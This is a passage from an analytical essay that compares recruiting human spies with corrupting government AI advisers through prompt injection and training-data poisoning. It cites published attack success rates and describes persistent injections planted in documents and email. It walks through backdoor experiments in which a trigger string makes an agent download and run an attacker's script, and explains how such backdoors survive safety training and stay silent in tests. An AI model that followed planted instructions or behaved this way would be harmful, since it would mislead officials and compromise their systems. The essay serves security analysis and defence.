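Injections can also last without a memory feature. A planted email stays in the inbox, where the assistant may retrieve it again when somebody asks a related question. Måløy also demonstrated that an attack on Copilot for Word could copy its hidden instructions into the finished document. Anyone who later used that document as a source could trigger them again, even if the attacker's original file was gone. In a hypothetical headquarters where each week's briefing starts from the last one, a single planted file could affect a long series of documents.

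### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish attack success rates for their models. To interpret these rates, a reader has to know how many attempts the attacker got and whether he could improve the attack after a failure.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both use tests from Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan held competitions in which people searched for injections that would make AI models do serious harm, such as leaking private data or making payments. Anthropic and OpenAI then ran a fixed selection of those attacks against their new models. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods. For the fixed attacks, the table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

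| Model | Type of attack | Attempts per scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | Fixed, 1,130 attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed, same 1,130 attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Fixed, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed, same 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no added safeguards | Refined on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
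| Claude Opus 5, coding, with safeguards | Refined on earlier models | 200 | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing, no added safeguards | Adaptive, by professional testers | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, web browsing, with safeguards | Adaptive, by professional testers | 10 | None |

The results for Opus 5 and Astra are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol took both fixed tests and did worse on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's selection was probably harder.

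In the first coding result, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but eventually in 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the success rate depends heavily on what counts as one trial. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.0056 and *k* = 200, that is about 67%, or 27 of the 40 scenarios. The actual number was lower because the successes were concentrated in some scenarios, while in others all 200 attempts failed. Finding a weak spot therefore matters more to an attacker than repeating the same attack.

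Resistance also varies with the task. Without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts but 29.7% of browsing attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test. However, VentureBeat reported that when it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. With safeguards, the 200-try figure fell to 57.1%. Five months later, in a computer-use test that also allowed 200 attempts, attackers beat Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios.

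OpenAI also reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't give the odds of a breach in actual use. Anthropic cites research from 2025 in which attackers got past many published defences by adapting to them.

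Tests by outsiders have also had mixed results. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, made 720 unsuccessful attempts against Claude models protected by auto mode, a set of safeguards that checks both incoming text and outgoing actions. Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. His attack led the assistant to run a malicious file, and the safeguards failed to stop it. It arguably was not a prompt injection, because it did not rely on the model obeying hidden text.

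A hostile service would face difficulties that these tests leave out. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know exactly how their target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts may give them away. But if government tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, as a former official told CNN, the service could test attacks privately on the commercial version and use only the one that worked best.

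The larger problem is that these tests mostly count harmful actions, such as deleting files or sending out private data, and do not count misleading summaries. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but a paragraph that leaves out one report looks like any other paragraph. The zero for Opus 5 with full safeguards is therefore weak evidence about whether an injection could slant a briefing. To measure that, testers would have to compare the model's summaries with and without the planted text and decide whether the differences would mislead a reader.

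### "Like having a spy in your ranks"

Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit and co-founded Legit Security, told Defense News that a prompt injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". He said it is as if an enemy had turned someone on the inside.

An injected assistant can often read everything the official's account can read, and the official still trusts its answers for the same reasons. The attacker gets an insider's position without having to find, persuade or pay anyone.

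A spy has chosen a side or been forced onto one. Ana Montes knew that she worked for Cuba, wanted to help it, and could judge which secrets would interest its government. An injected model doesn't know who wrote the instruction and has no aim of helping them. It follows the attacker's instruction for the same reason it follows the official's. It goes back to normal in a new conversation without the planted text or a poisoned memory. Because the model has no loyalty to the first attacker, a second hostile service could inject it an hour later for the opposite purpose.

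David C's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" is more accurate. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The human equivalent is an honest clerk who carries out a forged order. The clerk has no motive for investigators to discover, and checking his loyalty would not have prevented the mistake. Limiting what he can do in response to a stranger's letter would help more.

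David C quotes a simple rule of this kind: when a model processes information from an outside party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An adviser that had just read a stranger's email could not send messages or open classified files. The rule would be hard to apply in intelligence work because analysts need to combine secret and public material, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

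The US Army has spent at least $11 million on contracts for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data an AI model can reach. Caspi compared an injected model inside such a system to an insider shut in one room who cannot carry anything out. The confinement would limit theft, but the model could still give users misleading answers.

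## What each route costs and how many decisions it reaches

Moscow paid Aldrich Ames about $2.5 million, while researchers have estimated that some kinds of poisoned data cost under $100. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that poisoning is cheaper than spying. An intelligence service that wants to mislead a rival needs to know the cost of changing one important judgement, which depends on how hard it is to gain access and how many decisions the spy or AI adviser then affects.

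### What spies have earned

Herbig's study for PERSEREC has payment figures for 172 of its 209 Americans. More than half of them received nothing.

| Total payment | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 41 | 34 | 94 |
| $50–$999 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
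| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| People with known figures | 54 | 68 | 50 | 172 |

The authorities stopped 46 of the 94 unpaid people before they could hand anything over. Another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause and did not ask for money. Among the 78 who earned money, the median payment was between $10,000 and $99,999. The four millionaires were Ames, John Walker, Larry Wu-Tai Chin and Clyde Conrad, who all started spying before 1990.

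Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports similar figures from an older Defense Security Service database, in which 51 of 115 spies received nothing and four received at least $1 million. The two databases probably include many of the same people, so this is only weak confirmation.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) gives the official figures for Ames. The KGB paid him his first $50,000 in May 1985. He then received $20,000 to $50,000 at a time at lunches with a Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him over $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him. His CIA salary was under $70,000 a year.

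These payments are a poor guide to what each secret cost. On 13 June 1985 Ames handed over five to seven pounds of documents identifying more than ten of the best CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. According to the committee, which drew on interviews with Ames, the KGB had neither asked for the documents nor promised more money. Cherkashin, however, claims in his memoir that he persuaded Ames to do it. In both accounts, the KGB had paid only the first $50,000 when it received the most valuable material Ames ever gave it. Much of the other $2.45 million in effect rewarded him for what he had already done and encouraged him to continue.

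Robert Hanssen was cheaper, receiving at least $571,000 in cash over two decades. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) paid him at least $21,000 between 1979 and 1981, the KGB gave him at least $500,000 and three diamonds between 1985 and 1991, and Moscow paid him another $50,000 in 1999. His spying between 1985 and 1991 alone did hundreds of millions of dollars of damage to American intelligence programmes.

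Moscow paid both men for documents and names, so their earnings don't show what an intelligence service would pay for a slanted assessment. Ana Montes, who had a much better opportunity to slant one, took no salary for spying.

### Costs beyond the payments

No service publishes what it spends on officers' time, but the Ames case gives a rough idea of the work involved. The FBI later identified more than 14 meetings between Ames and Chuvakhin from May 1985 to July 1986, and both sides had to prepare for each one and explain it to colleagues. In a sense, the CIA was also funding these lunches, which it had approved because it thought Ames was assessing Chuvakhin as a possible American source. The CIA gained no source, and its approval gave the KGB a respectable reason to keep meeting its spy.

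Failed approaches are even harder to count, because somebody who refuses a recruiter and reports him never appears in a database of spies. Fischer found that the authorities caught almost 40% of volunteers in the act, compared with 7% of recruits. A service that does its own recruiting may therefore be gaining reliability in return for the effort, although the 7% covers only people who agreed to spy.

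Services also turn away good sources because they fear a trap. In July 1993, Hanssen tried to return to the GRU by approaching one of its officers in the garage of the officer's apartment block. He said he was from the FBI and had worked for the KGB, and offered a package about the FBI's double agents. The officer refused it, and Russia protested to the US government, apparently convinced that the FBI had staged the approach. The GRU could have had an experienced spy inside the FBI for very little.

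Recruiting a spy can also mean waiting years for results. Cuba recruited Montes in 1984, and the report on Cuba's armed forces that Bolton later attacked came out in 1998. If Cuba did want her to influence that report, it had to maintain her as an agent for about 14 years first. Hanssen broke off contact twice, first for four years and then for more than seven. Moscow could do nothing about it because he had never told his handlers who he was.

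Human sources and their families suffer the most. In Herbig's study, 21 people received life sentences and four killed themselves before prosecution. The Soviet authorities executed several of the CIA sources Ames had identified. A service may also lose its officers' access. After Ames's arrest, President Clinton ordered the expulsion of the senior Russian intelligence officer in Washington, and some members of Congress wanted to cut aid to Russia.

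A service that plants a false web page avoids nearly all of this. It needs no meetings, and if the page fails, nobody goes to prison. These advantages probably matter more than the difference between a spy's pay and the price of a domain name.

### Getting planted text into the right system

An attacker has to make the material and then get it into the system that the right officials use. A language model can write the material for almost nothing, but the cost of getting it in depends on the system. The low published figures, such as $60 for expired domain names and 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor, are for public data or experiments in which the researchers controlled the training set.

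GenAI.mil is one of the easier targets because its Gemini model consults cached Google results. But Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) notes that officials do not intend the portal's models for combat. A former defence official said new models undergo security testing involving the National Security Agency before they join the portal. Such tests could well find a software flaw but miss false information about a foreign port. OpenAI says it does not use data from the portal to train its models, so a disloyal user cannot poison ChatGPT by typing falsehoods into it.

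A service that wants to mislead commanders in a war would rather reach the classified networks. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI systems on these networks, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists an eighth, Oracle. Edwards reported in July that the Pentagon also wants to move GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

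A closed network keeps out a stranger's email and prevents the adviser from searching the live web. But it does not stop any poison that survived a commercial model's training on public text, because that arrives inside the weights. False documents and hidden instructions need another way in, such as the open-source reports that analysts import to combine with secret material.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' military AI. He calls poisoning cheap, but thinks compromising an adversary's AI engineer would offer the best chance of success, though it would also be the most difficult and dangerous option. He suggests that an intelligence service could also work through a university, a military contractor or somebody with access to stored training data. Conti gives no figures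 and no example of anyone having done this, so his article shows how one military lawyer sees the problem but doesn't establish what works.

If he is right, the attacker has to go back to recruiting people, with most of the drawbacks that brings. But while a spy who influences decisions directly has to be someone leaders listen to, an engineer who prepares training data never has to meet a leader or hold an opinion about foreign policy. He may not need a security clearance either. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, 44% had no current clearance, and some got secrets through accomplices or theft. A service therefore has many more candidates to choose from, and most of them attract less attention from counterintelligence than a presidential adviser does.

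### The price of one changed judgement

A simple formula puts these costs on one scale:

Expected judgements swayed = *p* × *n* × *q*

Here *p* is the chance that the spy or planted text gets in and survives long enough to have an effect. A spy has to agree, get the right job and not be caught first. Planted text has to pass the filters, survive later training and remain when the customer changes models. The number of decisions exposed to the corrupted source is *n*, and *q* is the chance of swaying each one. The cost of swaying one decision is the total cost divided by *p* × *n* × *q*.

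All the numbers in the next table are invented. In the last column, a service recruits an engineer to insert the text. It has a 50% chance of recruiting him, and the text then has a 10% chance of surviving the supplier's tests, so *p* is 5%.

| | Spy | Planted text | Planted text, entry harder | Text inserted by a recruited engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,010,000 |
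| Chance of entry and survival (*p*) | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Decisions exposed (*n*) | 20 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
| Chance of swaying each (*q*) | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected judgements swayed | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Price per judgement | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $202,000 |

With these numbers, planted text is a hundred times cheaper than the spy if it has a 1% chance of getting in. If that chance falls to 0.01%, as it might on a closed network, the advantage disappears. Writing the text more cheaply would not help much, because the service spends most of its money on attempts that fail.

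The engineer costs as much as the spy and is more likely to fail, but costs a fifth as much per judgement because so many people use the model. This is the best argument that AI advisers will change whom secret services recruit but won't make recruitment obsolete. But it depends on the invented figures of 10% and 2%, and nobody outside the services can say whether the real ones are close.

Multiplying three uncertain numbers also gives a very uncertain result. If each factor for the planted text could be ten times too high or too low, the price could be anywhere from $10 to $10 million. Laboratory success rates cover only part of *q*, because an official also has to believe the text, act on it and not get better information elsewhere.

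The routes also differ in how likely they are to sway any judgements at all. The planted text in the second column has a 1% chance of getting in and swaying about 100 judgements, and otherwise sways none. The spy has an even chance of swaying two. A 1% chance is of little use to a service that has to mislead a rival about one invasion. To have an even chance of getting in at least once, the service would need 69 independent attempts, which would cost $690,000 at $10,000 each. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance, it would need almost 7,000 attempts and about $69 million. Real attempts would not be independent, since a filter that rejects one page will probably reject others like it, though the second attempt should cost less than the first.

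Most queries don't matter to a hostile service, since much of the work is routine paperwork. If only 50 of the 5,000 queries concerned a decision the service wanted to influence, the price of each useful judgement would rise from $10,000 to $1,000,000. Several of those 50 might feed into the same decision, which would make the price per decision higher still.

The spy's price is also too low, because it leaves out the cost of failed recruitments. If each failure got an officer expelled, and the service valued that loss at another $1 million, the price per judgement would be $1.5 million.

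Conti points to a benefit the formula leaves out. A rival that learns somebody may have poisoned its AI might stop trusting it and go back to slower methods. That is a success for an attacker who only wants to slow the rival down, even if no judgement changed.

### One model in many offices

Military Times reported that a January 2026 memorandum made GenAI.mil the required generative AI platform for the US Navy and Marine Corps' sensitive unclassified work, and set a 30 April deadline for commands to move to it. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the portal to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. A planted error in the model could therefore reach many commands at once, and fewer people would read the drafts containing it.

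The error would also be the same in every office that uses the model. Suppose one office uses it to summarise reports from a port, a second uses it to draft an estimate, and a third uses it to check the estimate. A commander who sees all three agree may feel reassured, although all three relied on the same model.

The size of this effect depends on how independent the advisers are. Suppose a planted document has a 2% chance of misleading any one of them. If they failed independently, the chance that it would mislead all three would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 125,000. If they used the same model and retrieved the same document, the chance could be close to 1 in 50. A commander who assumed they were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 2,500.

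Human analysts share errors too, since they often read the same reports and have the same training. But other agencies contributed to the 1998 report on Cuba, and Montes could not write their drafts. If all the agencies had used the same model, corrupting it might have slanted every draft.

A spy may see only 20 decisions in his career, but he knows which ones his handler cares about and can keep quiet during the rest. Hanssen, for example, told the KGB that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of passing information to Moscow. He did so while Moscow could still use the warning. An attacker who poisons public data has to guess years ahead what officials will ask. One who plants documents or hidden instructions can guess later, but still doesn't see the meeting where the decision is made.

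For a broad and lasting aim, such as making a rival underestimate a country's navy, a model's influence over many decisions is worth more than a spy's ability to choose which ones to influence. If the aim depends on what one commander does on one night, a spy is probably better value, even at a hundred times the price.

### Using several models

One way to address shared error is to use models from different companies. The Pentagon has started to do this, though mainly for commercial reasons. It wants to avoid depending on one supplier, both on GenAI.mil and on its classified networks. An organisation that can switch suppliers easily can also drop a model it no longer trusts.

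An office with several models can use one to check another only if it gives both the same question and investigates when their answers differ, which takes up some of the time the models were supposed to save. A defence official described Gemini as useful for search and ChatGPT as better for work with text, so users may instead pick one model for each task.

It also works better against some attacks than others. A backdoor that an engineer inserted at one company should not appear in another company's model. Poisoned pages on the public web might affect several models, because developers train on much of the same text. A false document in a shared retrieval corpus could mislead every model that uses it. Chatbots from different companies have already repeated the same Pravda stories. Against false documents like these, an office would gain more from a second independent source of information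 than from a second model.

If models from three companies each handled a third of the 5,000 queries in the invented example, the recruited engineer's text would reach a third as many decisions, and the price per judgement would rise from $202,000 to $606,000. But the service would also have more people it could try to recruit, because it could look for an engineer at all three companies and would need only one who was willing.

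## Keeping control of a spy and of a planted trigger

The prices in the invented example apply only if a spy or a planted text, once in place, does what the service wants, which takes continuing control. A service can send a spy new instructions and ask him what happened, but anyone who plants a backdoor in a model's weights has to make nearly all the decisions before training begins.

### What a handler can do

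Suppose a recruited source is helping to draft an estimate of whether a rival will blockade a port. His handler can ask him to play down the evidence for a blockade, and hear at their next meeting that a colleague objected. The handler can then suggest a better argument, or tell him to drop the subject until the colleague loses interest. If the service later wants the rival alarmed, the source can start arguing the other way, though he will need a good excuse for changing his position.

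A good source also reports dangers that nobody asked him about, including ones that no one could have written instructions for years earlier. Kim Philby spied for Moscow while rising through MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey, tried to defect, and MI6 put Philby in charge of the case. *The Cambridge Spy Ring* (Ericson, 2026) describes how Philby warned his handler and then stalled. This gave Moscow time to send a squad that drugged Volkov and flew him and his wife home, where the authorities executed them.

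Control over a spy can fail in several ways. A spy who is short of news may invent some, as Garbo did before MI5 took him on. He may be unable to do what the service asks. In 1937, when Philby was a journalist in Spain, Moscow considered using him in a plot to assassinate General Franco, but his handler reported that he lacked the physical courage. A spy may break off contact, as Hanssen did twice, or the strain may become too much for him. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for Moscow, drank so heavily in Cairo in 1950 that the Foreign Office sent him home to recover, and by the following spring he could barely function.

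The service can also break its own link to the spy. During Stalin's purges, Moscow shot two officers who had handled Philby from Paris, and he lost touch with his Soviet contacts when war began in 1939. A takeover by the other side is the hardest failure to notice, because the handler goes on giving orders and receiving reports as before.

### Moscow's doubts about the Cambridge spies

Philby, Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross came out of the communist circles at Cambridge University in the early 1930s. Arnold Deutsch, an undercover Soviet officer, recruited Philby in 1934, and Philby gave him a list of others to approach. During the Second World War, the five had access to many of the British government's most sensitive secrets. Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park, Blunt at MI5, Philby and Burgess at MI6, and Maclean at the Foreign Office.

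Yet Moscow distrusted most of what they sent until 1943, according to Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*. The writer Ben Macintyre, whom it quotes, explains that the material aroused suspicion because there was so much of it and it was so good and consistent. Soviet officers began to think that British intelligence was running all five as double agents.

The suspicion was not absurd, though Macintyre blames it on the "insanely distrustful" world of Soviet espionage. MI5 was deceiving Germany in much this way at the time, and Moscow may even have heard about it from Blunt, who worked there. Ericson describes British background checks of the period as perfunctory, but somebody in Moscow could easily have doubted that a major power had been so careless five times.

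The five could not settle the question by insisting they were loyal, since a double agent would do the same. Accurate reports didn't settle it either, because a deceiver sends accurate reports to build trust. To use invented numbers, suppose a Soviet officer thought there was a 20% chance that a source was under British control. Suppose also that a loyal source's reports would prove accurate 90% of the time, and a controlled source's 80% of the time while the British were still building trust in him. One accurate report would then lower the officer's estimate only to about 18%. To change it much more, he would need a secret so damaging that the British would never have given it away on purpose, or a way of checking that didn't depend on the five.

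The operation continued despite the distrust. Ericson writes that Moscow quickly learned almost everything London was planning in diplomacy and intelligence until 1951, when Burgess and Maclean fled. But for part of the war, Moscow got less from its excellent sources than it could have because it did not believe them, even though it did everything a handler is supposed to do.

### The CIA's Cuban sources

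The CIA made the opposite mistake in Cuba. On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer serving in Czechoslovakia, drove across the border to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. According to Anderson and Van Atta's 1988 column *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was working for Fidel Castro. Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 double-agent operations against the CIA.

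Coffey (2012), in *Castro's Secrets*, puts the number at more than four dozen. His article, in the CIA's journal, reviews a book by Brian Latell, formerly the top American intelligence officer for Latin America, who interviewed many Cuban defectors. Havana found some of the CIA's spies and turned them. In other cases it learned whom a CIA officer was interested in and recruited that person first. It chose very young people who believed in the revolution, and one defector claimed that 95% of them worked without pay.

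The CIA did what handlers normally do. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes a press conference in Havana in July 1987 at which ten of the double agents displayed radios that they said the CIA had hidden for them in a picnic basket, a briefcase and toolboxes. They also displayed hollow artificial rocks in which it had left their money. They had met their CIA contacts in countries as far away as Japan. One said he had won a CIA commendation at the suggestion of its director, William Casey.

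Havana controlled all of this. Cuban intelligence received the CIA's questions and could tell from them what Washington did not know and what it was worried about. According to the ten, their contacts kept asking about Castro's health and travel habits. The ten took this as proof of a plot to kill him, though an intelligence service would want to know such things about any foreign leader. The answers the CIA received, and any signs of how well an operation was going, came from people Havana directed.

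A service can normally catch a false report by checking it against its other sources. This works badly when the rival controls nearly all of those sources and can make their stories agree. Similarly, the detector that Dahal and Xiong tested failed when every retrieved passage was false.

Running so many double agents takes a lot of work. "It's difficult to keep one double agent in play," Latell told an interviewer quoted by MercoPress (2012), and he believed Castro had personally managed them all in minute detail. A central manager can keep the stories consistent. But the officers who do the daily work know which sources are false, so one of them can expose much of the network by defecting, as Aspillaga did.

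Havana lost control of the deception once Aspillaga defected. From 6 July, Cuban television broadcast a six-part series that named American diplomats as CIA officers and presented Cuban double agents as heroes. The ten double agents at the press conference gave three explanations for going public: the CIA had already detected them, Cuba simply wanted to expose the CIA, and they had feared exposure. Anderson and Van Atta thought that Castro wanted to act before the CIA could use what Aspillaga told it. Their explanation fits the timing best. The double agents could no longer mislead the CIA, but they were still useful as propaganda.

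Aspillaga also offered the names of 350 Cuban spies abroad. Analysts cited by Time expected this to cripple Cuba's spying for several years, so Havana lost far more than the sources it had turned.

The CIA then had to decide whether to believe Aspillaga. One former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga might be misleading the agency too, and that he sounded "more like a cop" than an important intelligence officer. The television series partly supports his account, but Havana had obvious reasons to exaggerate its success. Later admissions by senior Americans are better evidence. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports that Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said double agents had duped the agency in Cuba and East Germany, and that Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the failure had lasted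 more than 20 years. Both statements come from an article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA chief historian who had sued the agency in 1996 over his treatment there.

The loyal spies that Moscow doubted and the disloyal ones that the CIA trusted all turned up to meetings, answered questions and sent plausible reports. A handler needs regular contact with a source to control them, but that contact doesn't prove the source is under control.

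### What a planted trigger has to do

A model with a backdoor will not confess, ask for more money or change sides after an argument with its handler. However, a backdoor that is supposed to change an official's decision has to meet four conditions:

- Survival: the planted behaviour has to last through whatever training the developer does after the model has read the poison.
- Firing: the trigger has to be in the text the model reads when the attacker needs it, and it has to work.
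- Silence: the behaviour has to stay hidden the rest of the time, including when testers and uninterested users ask similar questions.
- Usefulness: the behaviour has to help the attacker on the day it appears, possibly years after he chose it.

The best-known early test of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into models, then gave the models clean safety training, and the backdoors survived. A developer therefore could not assume that ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor it did not know about. But an attacker copying the method would need access to a late stage of a developer's work, which someone who can only post web pages does not have.

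### The Agentic Backdoors experiment

Hu and colleagues tested whether such a stranger could plant a lasting backdoor through pretraining alone. They trained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens in roughly half a million documents. The team then used only clean data to turn each model into an assistant that works by writing commands for the user's computer. This post-training used example conversations first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally tasks that software could mark automatically.

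The planted behaviour was a command to download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string, a run of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to place it where the assistant will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary string, any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Staff at the targeted company might type such a path while asking for help, in which case the attacker would not have to deliver anything.

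The table gives the results at the end of post-training for documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success on a single attempt | Success on at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 600 million | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) |
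| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |
| Rare string | 600 million | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

#### Survival

Post-training did not remove the backdoor and may have helped it appear. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-attempt rate averaged 30.2% just after pretraining, rose to 92.0% after the example conversations, and then stayed near that level. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to a freshly pretrained model not yet knowing the format in which an assistant receives requests.

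By contrast, the slanted opinions that Graf and colleagues planted mostly disappeared during instruction tuning. The studies used different models and doses, so the comparison is rough, but for now there is much better evidence that fixed commands survive than that the biases needed for influence operations do.

Documents that imitated a conversation did far worse. In the largest model, their 32-attempt rates were 3.2% for the ordinary string and zero for the rare one. Smaller doses also did badly. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the command never appeared after post-training.

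The ranges in the table matter to an attacker as much as the averages. The 1.7-billion-parameter models received the same dose of the same kind of poison, yet one run ended at 24.4% and another at 83.5%. In a separate single run with the rare string, a model of that size reached 20.8%, about five times the average in the main experiment, with a smaller share of poison. A hostile service that poisons a commercial model gets one training run, which it doesn't choose, and cannot predict the result.

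Success rose with model size in every comparison at the main dose. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but could not afford to test this. Developers of such models often add a middle stage of training on high-quality data, and nobody knows how that affects the poison.

#### Silence and firing

The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and after post-training they never did so on a standard set of 300 requests. When the team removed the rare string from its own test requests, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. That is very low for an experiment but might be too high for a government portal. If 2 million people each asked one question in a week, that rate would mean up to 1,200 unexplained attempts to download a script.

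The ordinary string worked about as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data (92.0%) as on paths that had (92.2%). The model had learned to react to a whole family of paths. This makes the attack more robust but harder to target, because any user with such a path could trigger it at any time. The controls did not include paths that named another company, so it is unclear how closely a path must resemble the poisoned ones.

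With the rare string, the attacker can pick the moment and the target, and can stop by no longer sending the trigger. This gives much more control than the ordinary string does, but the rare string was much less reliable in this experiment. Some of the gap in reliability may come from the test requests. The requests with the ordinary string asked for help setting up software, sometimes from a remote script, so downloading something was a natural reply. For the rare string, the team had excluded requests of that kind.

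#### One answer or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, because a working assistant will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one computer to run the script. That measure makes sense for breaking into a network, but not for an adviser whom an official consults once, reading one answer and then deciding. The relevant figures in that case are the single-attempt rates, which are about 51% for the ordinary string and under 2% for the rare one.

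The rare string also worked unevenly across prompts. If every attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed on about 44% of the prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. On those prompts the command appeared in about one try in six, and on the rest it did not appear in any of the 32 tries. An attacker who knew which requests were susceptible could do fairly well, but someone who poisoned the web years earlier cannot know how an official will phrase his question.

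Even a 51% rate is a problem for an influence operation in a way that it is not for a break-in. If the command needed for a break-in fails to appear, the user gets a normal reply and the attacker can wait for the next one. In an influence operation, the official gets an honest assessment whenever the slanted advice fails to appear. If two analysts asked a model the same question and it gave the slanted answer half the time, they would get conflicting answers half the time, and one of them might ask why.

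#### Usefulness

The planted command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script it downloads whenever he likes without touching the model, so he can give a backdoor planted in 2026 a new task in 2028. He would also learn from a request for the script that his backdoor had survived and where it was running. This assumes that the computer can reach his website, which it should not be able to do from a closed military network.

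Slanted advice has nothing equivalent. An assessment that a certain port is quiet may help the attacker one year and harm him the next, but the wording is already in the weights. A planted bias would have to adapt to whatever situation the official describes.

### Feedback and new tasks

No experiment has directly compared a spy with an AI attack, so the following comparison is an inference from how the attacks work.

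| | Recruited source | Backdoor in the weights | Planted document or hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task | At the next contact | Needs new poison and another training run, unless the behaviour fetches something the attacker can edit | Edit the page or send another message |
| News of the result | The source reports back, truthfully or not | Usually none | Usually none, unless the attack also sends data out |
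| Correcting a mistake | The source can explain it away | Not possible in that version | Edit or remove the text |
| Pausing | Tell the source to wait | Stop sending a rare trigger; an ordinary one keeps working | Remove the text, though saved copies and memories may remain |

Somebody who poisons training data may not learn whether the developer collected his pages, whether they passed the filters or whether the backdoor survived post-training. Even if the backdoor survived, the next version of the model may not have it. He can test the trigger on a public version, but a government's copy may have different instructions, safeguards or later training. Testing also requires him to type the trigger into the developer's system, which may log it. When the customer changes models, as the Pentagon did with Maven, the attacker may keep planning around a backdoor in a model the customer no longer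 uses.

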